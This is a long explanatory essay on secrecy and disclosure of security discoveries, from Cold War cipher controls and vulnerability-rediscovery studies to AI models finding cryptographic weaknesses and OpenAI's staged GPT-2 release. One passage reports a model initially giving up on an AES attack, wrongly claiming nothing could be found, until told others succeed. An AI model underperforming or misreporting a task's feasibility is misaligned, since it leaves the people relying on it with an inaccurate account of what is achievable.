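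Voluntary review worked only if everyone who had a copy cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a pioneer of public-key encryption. Xerox agreed, but copies had already gone to reviewers. One copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, who posted it online.

Export controls had more legal force. The government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to send it abroad. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program that let ordinary people use public-key encryption for email. Friends put it online, and people overseas were soon using it. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging anyone. The rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the source code of a later version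 on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it.

In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government over the licence it said he needed to publish a cipher he had designed. A district judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but withdrew its ruling so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before that hearing, and the appeals court never settled the question. The argument would be harder to make for a model's weights, because Bernstein could show that programmers read source code to learn one another's ideas, and nobody can read billions of numbers that way.

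The controls failed to keep knowledge of strong encryption in the United States, but they affected what most people used. American companies often sold foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys, of which there are only about a trillion. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days by trying possible keys on borrowed computers. Intelligence agencies could presumably do this faster, so weak products may have helped them for years. Some websites still accepted that era's weak keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

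### The secrets that nobody knows about

Secrecy did not prevent outsiders from independently discovering public-key encryption or differential cryptanalysis. It did not keep RC4 private, and American law could not keep PGP in the country. These cases support the containment argument less strongly than they seem to, because they are a biased sample that excludes any secret an agency has kept successfully.

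Suppose agencies have made 100 important discoveries since 1945, outsiders have repeated ten of them, and the other 90 are still secret. The public would know about only those ten, so secrecy would have failed in every case the public knew about. GCHQ might never have disclosed Ellis's work if Diffie and Hellman had not published first.

Nobody outside the agencies knows how large the hidden part of the sample is. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. Outsiders got a rare look at hidden work in 2012, when researchers took apart Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in the Middle East. Its makers had used a mathematical attack to forge a Microsoft certificate. The attack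 was similar to one academics had published, but different enough that Flame's makers must have developed it separately. If security companies had not caught the program, the attack might still be secret.

So the history shows that outsiders can rediscover a cryptographic secret within three to 16 years, but not how often they do. Records of software flaws are better for estimating that, since researchers can count how often two people report the same flaw. The delays in cryptography may have been long because hardly anyone outside governments and a few companies did research on ciphers in the early 1970s. A company with a capable AI model can now set many copies of it to work on the same problem.

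### The attacks that Anthropic published

In July Anthropic published attacks it had found with Mythos Preview on two cryptographic algorithms, HAWK and a reduced version of AES (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, and was a candidate for a future US post-quantum standard. Experts had examined it for two years, but in about 60 hours the model found a symmetry in its mathematics that they had missed. For the smallest version, this cut the work needed to recover a key from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security, which would remove much of the reason for choosing it.

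The model also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used traditional cipher. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. The improved attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a trillion messages a second, that would take more than a trillion years. Cryptographers study such attacks to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has.

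Each result cost around $100,000 in model use. The researcher who supervised the HAWK work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly advised on organisation. The AES attack was harder to check. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right, whereas anyone can run the attack on the small version of HAWK and see that it recovers the key.

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions that underlie the main post-quantum standards. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. A new panel of experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had access before publication. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers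 say* that the panel calculated the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ operations even against the weakest versions of the standards. The panel called the attack "galactic", a term computer scientists use for a method that is better in theory but requires far too much computation to use.

The panel expected others to improve the attack but could not say whether they would ever make it practical. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself had less long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind the standards use. Ben-Sasson recommends having alternatives ready, including hash-based cryptography, which relies on a kind of digital fingerprint. He heads StarkWare, a company built on hash-based technology, so he has a stake in that advice, but the review group also recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations.

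### Why the companies withheld the other weaknesses

Anthropic ended its July post by asking what researchers should do if a model found weaknesses with immediate real-world consequences. By the joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in cryptography in use, and had chosen to tell the US government and withhold the details. Anthropic said the two companies had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when.

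The published attacks were all useless to a criminal or a spy. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and nobody could carry out the attacks on ML-KEM or seven-round AES. Whether people use the cipher can't fully explain the different treatment, because Anthropic published the attack on ML-KEM even though ML-KEM is widely used. It helps protect about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the web.

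The withheld weaknesses seem closer to practical use, but it isn't clear how close. The NSA and two other US agencies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid, but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called it "the domain of national security", which suggests an attack that needs a government's resources, though the public can't check this.

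Fixing cryptography is also much slower once it is in use. When Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the problem in June, they could change or abandon the scheme before anyone relied on it. Replacing deployed cryptography means updating browsers, servers, bank cards and military radios worldwide. Britain's timetable allows until the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems.

Repairing a software flaw stops later attacks through it, but even a perfect replacement for a broken cipher leaves old messages exposed. A spy who recorded encrypted messages in 2020 can read them whenever someone publishes a way to break the cipher they used. Keeping the attack secret therefore protects past messages as well as future ones. Since most secrets become less sensitive with age, a delay of several years would be worth having even if the attack eventually came out.

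### What an unnamed weakness gives away

Would-be attackers could learn from the joint statement roughly where to look. Outsiders had begun narrowing the search three days earlier, when the NSA published guidance for operators of the most sensitive American networks. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA told these operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

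Soghoian collected the guesses that followed. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, compared the methods on the NSA's list and suggested the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common form of public-key cryptography. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which may mean no more than that an attack is faster than it should be. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the guidance.

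None of this confirms which algorithm is weak, and an earlier, similar puzzle was never clearly solved. In August 2015 the NSA announced that it was time to prepare for post-quantum cryptography, and advised those who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. The odd wording and timing led to much speculation, including about whether the agency had found a way to break elliptic curves. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) tries to sort through the theories. Over the next decade nobody published a practical attack on the standard curves.

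The December announcement is more informative because it confirms that weaknesses exist and that AI models can find them. How much this helps depends on the searcher's budget. If a search costs $100,000, like those behind Anthropic's July results, trying ten possible targets costs $1 million, and knowing the right one saves $900,000. That saving would matter to a university group. A government could easily pay for all ten searches, so it mainly needs a good enough model. The actual searches may have cost much more or less.

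Being told that a weakness exists may also help an AI model find it. When Anthropic first asked Mythos Preview to attack AES, the model gave up early, reporting that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. It did better after a researcher told it that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and don't try. Anyone searching for the withheld weaknesses can now truthfully tell a model that others have succeeded. Nobody has measured the effect, but it is easy to try. The announcement also gives people a reason to spend longer checking a promising result, as Anthropic's researchers did with AES, instead of dismissing it as a mistake.

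The companies and the government accepted these drawbacks in order to warn people. Google and Mozilla responded by bringing forward their moves to newer encryption. However, defenders who receive only a vague warning do not know what to replace first. Soghoian fears that organisations will rush the change without enough testing and cause outages. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost much of its value, although nobody had said publicly that the discoveries affected it.

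The British agency described the discovery as new, but the NSA might have known about it for years, as it had known about differential cryptanalysis. Soghoian considers this the central unanswered question. If the NSA knew, Anthropic and OpenAI rediscovered another government secret, and at least one organisation has been able to use the weaknesses for some time. Otherwise, the two companies found something that a large staff of government mathematicians had missed.

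### Caution in disclosure and slower discovery

Goldwasser, whose essay the companies cited, distinguishes disclosing a discovery carefully from slowing discovery itself. She supports careful disclosure when a finding could threaten systems in use, because people need time to understand the problem and protect themselves. She also welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers.

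Her objection to slowing discovery is partly about trust. Cryptographers cannot prove that most ciphers are secure, so they rely on those that many capable people have tried and failed to break. If fewer people try, the ciphers that survive deserve less trust. FEAL's designers, for example, would have built it differently if they had known what the NSA knew.

Goldwasser has a commercial interest in how people judge Anthropic's lattice results. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which she mentions in her essay. The company sells homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data while it stays encrypted. Such encryption usually relies on structured lattices, so Duality benefits if customers believe the results are no cause for alarm. But the review group reached the same view of the immediate danger as she did, and her call for more research into attacks could hurt Duality if someone breaks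 the mathematics its products depend on.

In practice, restricting disclosure was already hard to separate from restricting discovery. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carried a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see important findings first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead.

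The case for a pause is reasonable. Someone can steal or leak a written attack on a widely used cipher, as happened to RC4, but a thief can't take a discovery the company hasn't made. The company may gain more from protecting its existing findings, and the models that produced them, than from making another. One of the anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates also hold for cryptography, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead.

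The proposed rules would also affect who can help. Many of the world's cryptographers are not American, and AI companies employ some of them. One of the sources said the government could classify some foreign researchers' own work and then forbid them to read it. The secrecy order Davida faced on his invention in 1978 did not bar him from knowing what was in it.

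## What vulnerability disclosure shows about partial secrets

Researchers have used records of reported software flaws to estimate how often someone finds a flaw that another person already knows about. People in software security also have decades of experience with partial secrets, where the public knows that a flaw exists but not what it is.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do things on a computer that they should not be able to do, such as reading another person's files. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw. Until a patch exists, people call the flaw a zero-day, after the number of days the software's maker has known about it.

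### Secrecy, full disclosure and deadlines

People who favour secrecy argue that publishing a vulnerability helps attackers, most of whom could not have found it on their own. Software makers had further reasons to favour secrecy, because a public flaw is embarrassing and a patch costs money.

Supporters of full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once, reply that skilled attackers may already know about the flaw, and that users can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about. They also distrusted software companies, many of which ignored private reports in the 1990s. Some companies even threatened to sue the people who sent them. Researchers responded by posting details on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with a working exploit. This forced companies to act, but it also made the details available to attackers.

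Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and tells the public later. A maker who controls the timing can put off the patch indefinitely, and fixed deadlines address this. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a US-funded group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports to software makers, said it would normally publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch was ready. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days when it started in 2014. The following January it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk, and Google added a short grace period for patches that were nearly ready. Of the flaws that Project Zero had reported and makers had fixed by 2019, about 96% were fixed within the deadline.

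In 2025 Project Zero went further and began deliberately revealing that flaws exist. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now names the product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. It wants companies that build on the product to be ready to pass the patch on, and thinks this much information is of little use to attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosing software flaws often helps defenders. The software's maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it with little effort. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where an attacker or defender would obtain the knowledge even if nobody published it. Secrecy gives less protection when attackers are more likely to obtain the knowledge this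 way.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure this and got quite different answers.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the American research institute RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to a private collection of 207 exploits. It belonged to a group they call BUSBY, whose researchers had found nearly all the underlying vulnerabilities between 2002 and 2015. Ablon and Bogart believed the collection resembled what a sophisticated government might hold. They searched public records to see which of the vulnerabilities other people had since found and disclosed.

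They then imagined an organisation that checks its collection at regular intervals and discards any vulnerabilities that have become public. The median loss per check would be 5.76% of its vulnerabilities with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days, though the yearly losses varied a lot. Over the whole period, about 40% of the vulnerabilities became public, including eight that BUSBY disclosed itself.

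*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used records of flaws reported to software makers and counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. The first version, published in July, concluded that people independently find 15 to 20% of vulnerabilities at least twice within a year. CyberSecPolitics (2017), a security blog, objected to how the paper counted duplicates for Google's Chrome browser. The paper relied on labels showing that staff had merged two records, which doesn't mean that two people had found the same flaw.

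Herr and colleagues went through the records again by hand. They found that Google's own automated testing had produced many of the duplicates, and that some people had reported the same flaw more than once. Their revised paper, published that October, has these figures for serious flaws:

| Software | Flaws examined | Found by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
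| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The low figure for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, probably reflects poor records. Heartbleed, a serious flaw, had been in OpenSSL's code for years when a Google researcher and a Finnish company separately found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's list credits only the Google researcher.

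### Why the two studies disagree

The gap is widest over short periods. Herr and colleagues found that a second party had reported 20.2% of the Android flaws within three months, compared with less than 1% of BUSBY's collection within 90 days.

Part of the explanation is that the studies looked at different flaws. BUSBY chose vulnerabilities it could turn into useful exploits, across the products of 64 companies and projects. The flaws in the other study came from a few popular products, and companies reward people for reporting flaws in them. Many people search such products, often with the same automated tools, so they are more likely to find the same flaws. Even in these products, a second person may be less likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that a second person reported 16.9% of flaws in its most serious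 category and 28.1% in the next.

They also counted different events. The RAND study counted a BUSBY vulnerability as found only once it became public. As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, critics of government secrecy worry more about adversaries who find a flaw and keep quiet, and the RAND study could not detect those cases. Herr and colleagues could not detect them either, because a criminal who finds a flaw in Android does not report it to Google. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a talk on the RAND results, Ablon said the ideal would be to compare several private collections, but their owners have obvious reasons to refuse.

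Some of the rediscoveries may have been less independent than they looked. Herr and colleagues give the example of two well-known Google researchers who had published several flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner. Anyone following their work would have guessed that the scanner contained more. Premise 2 of the containment argument predicts this effect, which makes two searchers' findings overlap more than they would by chance.

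### How long a secret flaw survives

If a secret has the same chance $r$ of being found each year, the chance that it survives for $t$ years is

$$(1-r)^t.$$

At the RAND rate of 5.7% a year, about 75% of secret flaws would remain secret for five years, because $0.943^5 \approx 0.75$. At 20% a year, close to the figure for Android, 33% would. After ten years, the shares would be 56% and 11%.

An organisation with many secrets will probably lose some even at the lower rate. If it holds ten vulnerabilities, each with a 5.7% chance of discovery within a year, its chance of keeping all ten for that year is $0.943^{10}$, or 56%. With 50 vulnerabilities, the chance of keeping them all is 5%. These figures assume that one discovery does not make another more likely.

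Neither study supplies quite the number the formula needs. Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long individual exploits lasted, using 127 for which they had enough information. Half became public within 5.07 years, whereas the formula with 5.7% predicts that only a quarter would. A yearly rate of nearly 13% would fit that result better. The 5.7% comes from a collection that includes old products nobody maintains and flaws whose status was uncertain. It is also the loss in a typical year, so a few very bad years hardly affect it. The estimate of individual lifetimes leaves out the old products and uncertain cases, and is probably the better guide for deciding whether to keep a particular flaw secret.

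The figures from Herr and colleagues are even harder to use as yearly rates. They could observe a second report only between the first report and the patch, because nobody gains anything by reporting a flaw that has already been patched. More than 60% of the rediscoveries they saw in Chrome and Android came within a month. If those flaws had not been patched, other people might have kept finding them, perhaps more slowly once the easy ones had been found.

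The risk also seems to fall with age. A quarter of BUSBY's exploits became public within about 18 months, but another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant predictors of which exploits would last, among features such as the type of flaw or whether outsiders could read the program's code. With so few exploits, they could easily have missed a real difference. For now, a government that wants to keep only the exploits least likely to become public has little evidence for choosing them.

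### The domain-name flaw of 2008

The domain-name system uses servers to look up the numerical address of the computer that holds a website. In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, accidentally found a way to make these servers store false addresses. An attacker could have used it to send a bank's customers to a fake site without their noticing.

Almost all domain-name software had the same flaw, so a patch from one maker would have alerted attackers to the flaw in the rest. Kaminsky told a small group in March, and on March 31 experts met at Microsoft to plan a joint response. CERT then contacted about 150 software makers. They worked on the problem for 14 weeks without the details becoming public, and released their patches together on July 8.

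Kaminsky announced that day that the flaw existed and was serious, but withheld the details until a conference on August 6. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*, he also asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days, to give companies time to install the patches.

Many did so anyway. On July 21 Halvar Flake, a specialist in taking software apart, published a guess on his blog. Flake doubted that silence would gain anyone time, because a determined attacker could make the same guess. The guess was essentially right, and Matasano, a security company that already knew the details, confirmed it in a post beginning "The cat is out of the bag". According to eWeek, Matasano removed the post and apologised the same day, but people could still find a copy through Google. The details had stayed secret for 13 days instead of 30.

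A public exploit appeared two days later, and attacks were confirmed by July 30. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008) measured how quickly people installed the patches. In a sample of home users, 70% were vulnerable at the start and 47% after the first weekend, with little change in the second week. So nearly half were probably still exposed when the details came out. In a sample of servers, 62% were vulnerable at first and 25% after a month.

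Faber worked for CERT, which had helped to organise the response, and concluded that the response had worked. Faber judged that the long private phase had added very little risk, and that 30 days would have been enough for most of the patching if the details had stayed secret. Edge (2008), in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*, was more critical and blamed the confusion on the attempt to contain the information. Bruce Schneier was surprised that the secret had lasted as long as it did. In *The DNS Vulnerability* (Schneier on Security), he argued that too many people knew the details, and that others who knew the general idea were clever enough that they would work out the rest.

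Faber's measurements support the case for the delay. Attackers had to wait about three weeks after the patches came out, and many people installed them in that time. The details stayed private for 14 weeks while about 150 companies were involved, but for less than two weeks after the public learned there was something to find. The announcement contributed to this, but so did the patches, which showed which part of the software needed strengthening, and Matasano's confirmation that one of the many guesses was correct. Kaminsky could hardly have avoided the announcement, though, because dozens of companies patching the same component on the same day would have attracted attention even if he had said nothing.

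The patch was also incomplete. It made the attack harder, but Edge reports that one programmer still fooled a patched server in under ten hours over a very fast local network.

### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero told Intel and two other chip designers about flaws in their processors, now called Meltdown and Spectre. The flaws let a program read data it should not be able to see, such as passwords. They affected most computers then in use, and some of the affected chips were about 20 years old.

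Before the companies said anything publicly, two more teams found Meltdown, one at Graz University of Technology in Austria and one at the German company Cyberus. A group that included the cryptographer Paul Kocher found Spectre. Nobody had reported these flaws for two decades, and then several teams did so within months. None of them needed to hear about Horn's discovery. Researchers had been publishing work on related weaknesses in processors, and in July 2017 one of them, Anders Fogh, described a failed attempt at something very similar. A constant yearly rate therefore does not allow for the possibility that a flaw stays hidden for a long time and then becomes easy to find.

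The companies planned to announce the flaws on January 9, 2018, but preparing a defence exposed them sooner. Linux is developed in public, and outsiders noticed its programmers rushing through a large change that would make computers slower, without properly explaining why. On January 2, journalists reported that Intel's chips had a serious flaw. The next day, a researcher in Amsterdam showed that he had reproduced the attack, and the companies announced the flaws six days early.

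By then the secret had lasted seven months, long enough for the largest companies to prepare. But some smaller cloud providers learned of the flaws from the news, and so did the US government's computer emergency team, which Intel had chosen not to tell. Telling more people makes a leak more likely, while those who aren't told have to start work on the same day as attackers.

### EternalBlue

Governments sometimes keep a vulnerability secret so that they can use it. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies weigh the intelligence they could gain against the danger to everyone who uses the software. They consider how likely someone else is to find the flaw, so the two 2017 studies attracted a lot of interest in Washington.

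The NSA built EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in how Windows shares files, and reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. At the RAND rate, a flaw has about a 75% chance of lasting that long, so it is unsurprising that this one did. A theft ended the secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had obtained a collection of the agency's hacking tools, and began releasing them in August 2016.

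The NSA warned Microsoft, which published a patch in March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. On May 12 the WannaCry worm used it to spread by itself from computer to computer, locking files and demanding payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June a second worm, NotPetya, which they attributed to Russia, used the same exploit and caused damage the White House estimated at $10 billion.

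The survival formula covers only rediscovery, so it understates the risk of keeping a secret like this one. A thief can also take an agency's whole collection of flaws at once, along with ready-to-use exploits, while rediscovery usually exposes one flaw at a time. Herr and colleagues counted five serious vulnerabilities in the leak and found that outsiders had previously discovered only one of them. Five is too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that most of these secrets would have lasted longer without the theft.

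### Why a patch is also a disclosure

WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft had published a patch that protected against it. Most of the victims were organisations that had not installed the patch or that ran versions of Windows that had no patch.

Attackers can learn about a vulnerability from its patch, even if the software's maker explains nothing, by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. In 2008 American researchers showed that software could do this automatically, turning several of Microsoft's patches into simple exploits within minutes. Users who install the patch promptly are protected, but those who delay can be worse off than before its release, because more people now know how to attack them.

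Makers sometimes try to reduce this danger by describing the flaw vaguely or quietly including the patch in a routine update, which gives users less reason to hurry. Ablon and Bogart found a flaw that the public record described as only able to crash a system, when BUSBY had used it to gain greater control of the machine. An administrator who read that record might reasonably have dealt with other problems first.

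Some users never get a patch. About 6% of BUSBY's exploits worked on products that their makers no longer supported, so those vulnerabilities will last as long as anyone keeps using the products. Another 10% worked only on older versions, because programmers had rewritten the code and removed the flaw without realising it was there. Users who hadn't upgraded were still vulnerable, and nobody had told them they needed to upgrade.

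Publishing patches still seems worthwhile. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chrome and Firefox, concluded that finding and fixing flaws makes it clearly harder for attackers to find ones they can use.

### What AI has changed

AI models have greatly increased the number of security flaws people find. By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year, more than twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security.

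VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. With a steady share and a total that more than doubles, the number of exploited flaws also more than doubles, to about 1,400. But the increase in discoveries has not made the average flaw more likely to be used. Attackers need only one way in, and they may already have had as many as they could use. The 1.4% figure covers only attacks that somebody has noticed, and attackers will first exploit some of this year's flaws later.

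The 2017 studies measured rediscovery by people, and AI could make it much more common. Ablon and Bogart noted that even a deeply buried flaw may be found twice if several researchers use the same technique. Many people now have the same few models, or models trained on much the same text. In Anthropic's tests after the June recall, models from three developers all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. The models were given a set task and told where to look, so the results can't be used to estimate a rate for open-ended searches. If searches with similar models raised the chance of rediscovery to 10% a month, only 28% of secret flaws would stay secret for a year, compared with 94% at the RAND rate.

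How much two searches overlap also depends on how many flaws there are to find. If two teams each find 100 flaws at random in the same program, they will have about one in common if it contains 10,000 flaws and about 50 if it contains 200. Before AI models could find flaws, Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful, while the security analyst Dan Geer thought they were scarce enough for the US government to buy and disclose most of those on sale. If Schneier is right, fixing 100 flaws does little to stop an attacker with a similar model, who can find others. If Geer is right, the same work removes many of the flaws the attacker could have used, and AI could eventually make popular software much safer.

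Exploits now also follow patches more quickly and cost less to develop. BUSBY's researchers typically needed 22 days to write a working exploit for a vulnerability they had found. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that a model can now do similar work cheaply, starting from a published fix. In 2008, a month was a reasonable time to allow for patching, and about a quarter of the servers in Faber's sample were still vulnerable after that month. A month is too long if an attacker can have an exploit soon after the patch appears.

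Fixing flaws still lags far behind finding them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by November VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed.

This makes the usual 90-day deadline harder to defend, but also harder to shorten. The deadline is based on the assumption that few others will find the flaw in the meantime, which was true of BUSBY's collection and much less true of Android, even before AI. A shorter deadline would give attackers less time to find the flaw before users are warned. But overworked volunteers would miss the deadline more often, and the details would then become public before there was a patch.

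## Whether lessons from computer security apply to AI models

When OpenAI delayed publishing its language model GPT-2 in 2019, it described the delay in terms borrowed from the disclosure of software flaws, and many of its critics used the same terms. The comparison fits some uses of AI much better than others, mainly because people can patch software but have no similar fix for a disease or for the habit of trusting a familiar voice.

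### GPT-2 and "responsible disclosure"

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, though even on familiar subjects such as Brexit only about half its attempts were reasonable. The announcement listed possible misuses, including fake news, impersonation, online abuse and spam. OpenAI initially published only a small version, with 124 million weights, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It published versions with 355 million weights in May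 and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, rejected the comparison that same February. EFF pointed out that a software maker can fix a flaw once someone reports it, but no maker can fix the public's tendency to believe convincing text. EFF also objected that coordinated disclosure ends in publication, while OpenAI had set no date for publishing GPT-2. EFF did not think waiting would reduce the danger, since powerful institutions would soon build similar models. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2, which resolved only the complaint about the date.

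Two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language models, released their own full-size version of GPT-2 soon after OpenAI's August release. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted the code of another model, Grover, and rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description, guessing at how the company had cleaned it. On most test collections, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month, so OpenAI's delay of several months was hard to justify. The students also published their training data, which people were still downloading almost 500,000 times a month four years later, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral*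 (2023).

Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. In *Grover*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that the model itself was the best detector of its own articles, with 92% accuracy, and argued that defenders therefore needed public access to strong text generators. Zellers added in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that the largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so a serious adversary could build something bigger. Even so, the team at first gave the largest version's weights only to researchers who applied, and more than 30 groups received them.

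According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model with 1.6 billion weights, he accepted that there were dangers but treated them as a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* makes a direct comparison with information security, arguing that researchers need access to the tools to guard against their misuse.

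### How the feared harms turned out

By November 2019 OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Its staff had been watching forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding and had mostly lost interest by May. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussion, which would make it a small example of an attention hazard. Its staff could not see what governments were doing, though they knew several had experimented with the model.

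The delay probably did little to bring this about. When researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version published in August scored 6.72. Anyone who wanted to produce fake news therefore had access to nearly the same tool from August, and the full model was freely available from November.

Detection, which the advocates of openness had counted on, was less successful. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the text generated by the full model. In August OpenAI had estimated that a system in real use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A website that checked a million genuine posts would wrongly flag 50,000 of them at an error rate of 5%, and 1,000 at 0.1%.

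Language models did eventually produce large amounts of spam and propaganda, but writing the text had never been the hardest part of a disinformation campaign. In 2024 OpenAI reported that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models for covert propaganda without reaching much larger audiences. Looking back on the GPT-2 decision that year, Jack Clark, who had worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic, concluded that well-founded forecasts of AI harms tend to come true at some point, but that forecasters are bad at judging when, on what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By 2024, training a model like GPT-2 cost around $20.

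When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in 2026, many people recalled OpenAI's GPT-2. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic could support its warning with thousands of real software flaws, while OpenAI had only been able to list things that might go wrong.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's five factors

In a 2020 paper written partly in response to the GPT-2 debate, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders. They leave out accidents and the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so publishing research can be bad for security and still be worthwhile.

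**Counterfactual possession**, meaning whether someone would get the knowledge without its publication, applies to both attackers and defenders. Attackers may discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this by the most capable attacker, since a government may not need a published model but many spammers and fraudsters would. Defenders may not need the publication either. Facebook, for instance, employs many AI researchers and could work out for itself how a text generator might flood its site. A warning also helps defenders less when the misuse is obvious, as it was with GPT-2, than when it concerns a flaw hidden in a million lines of code.

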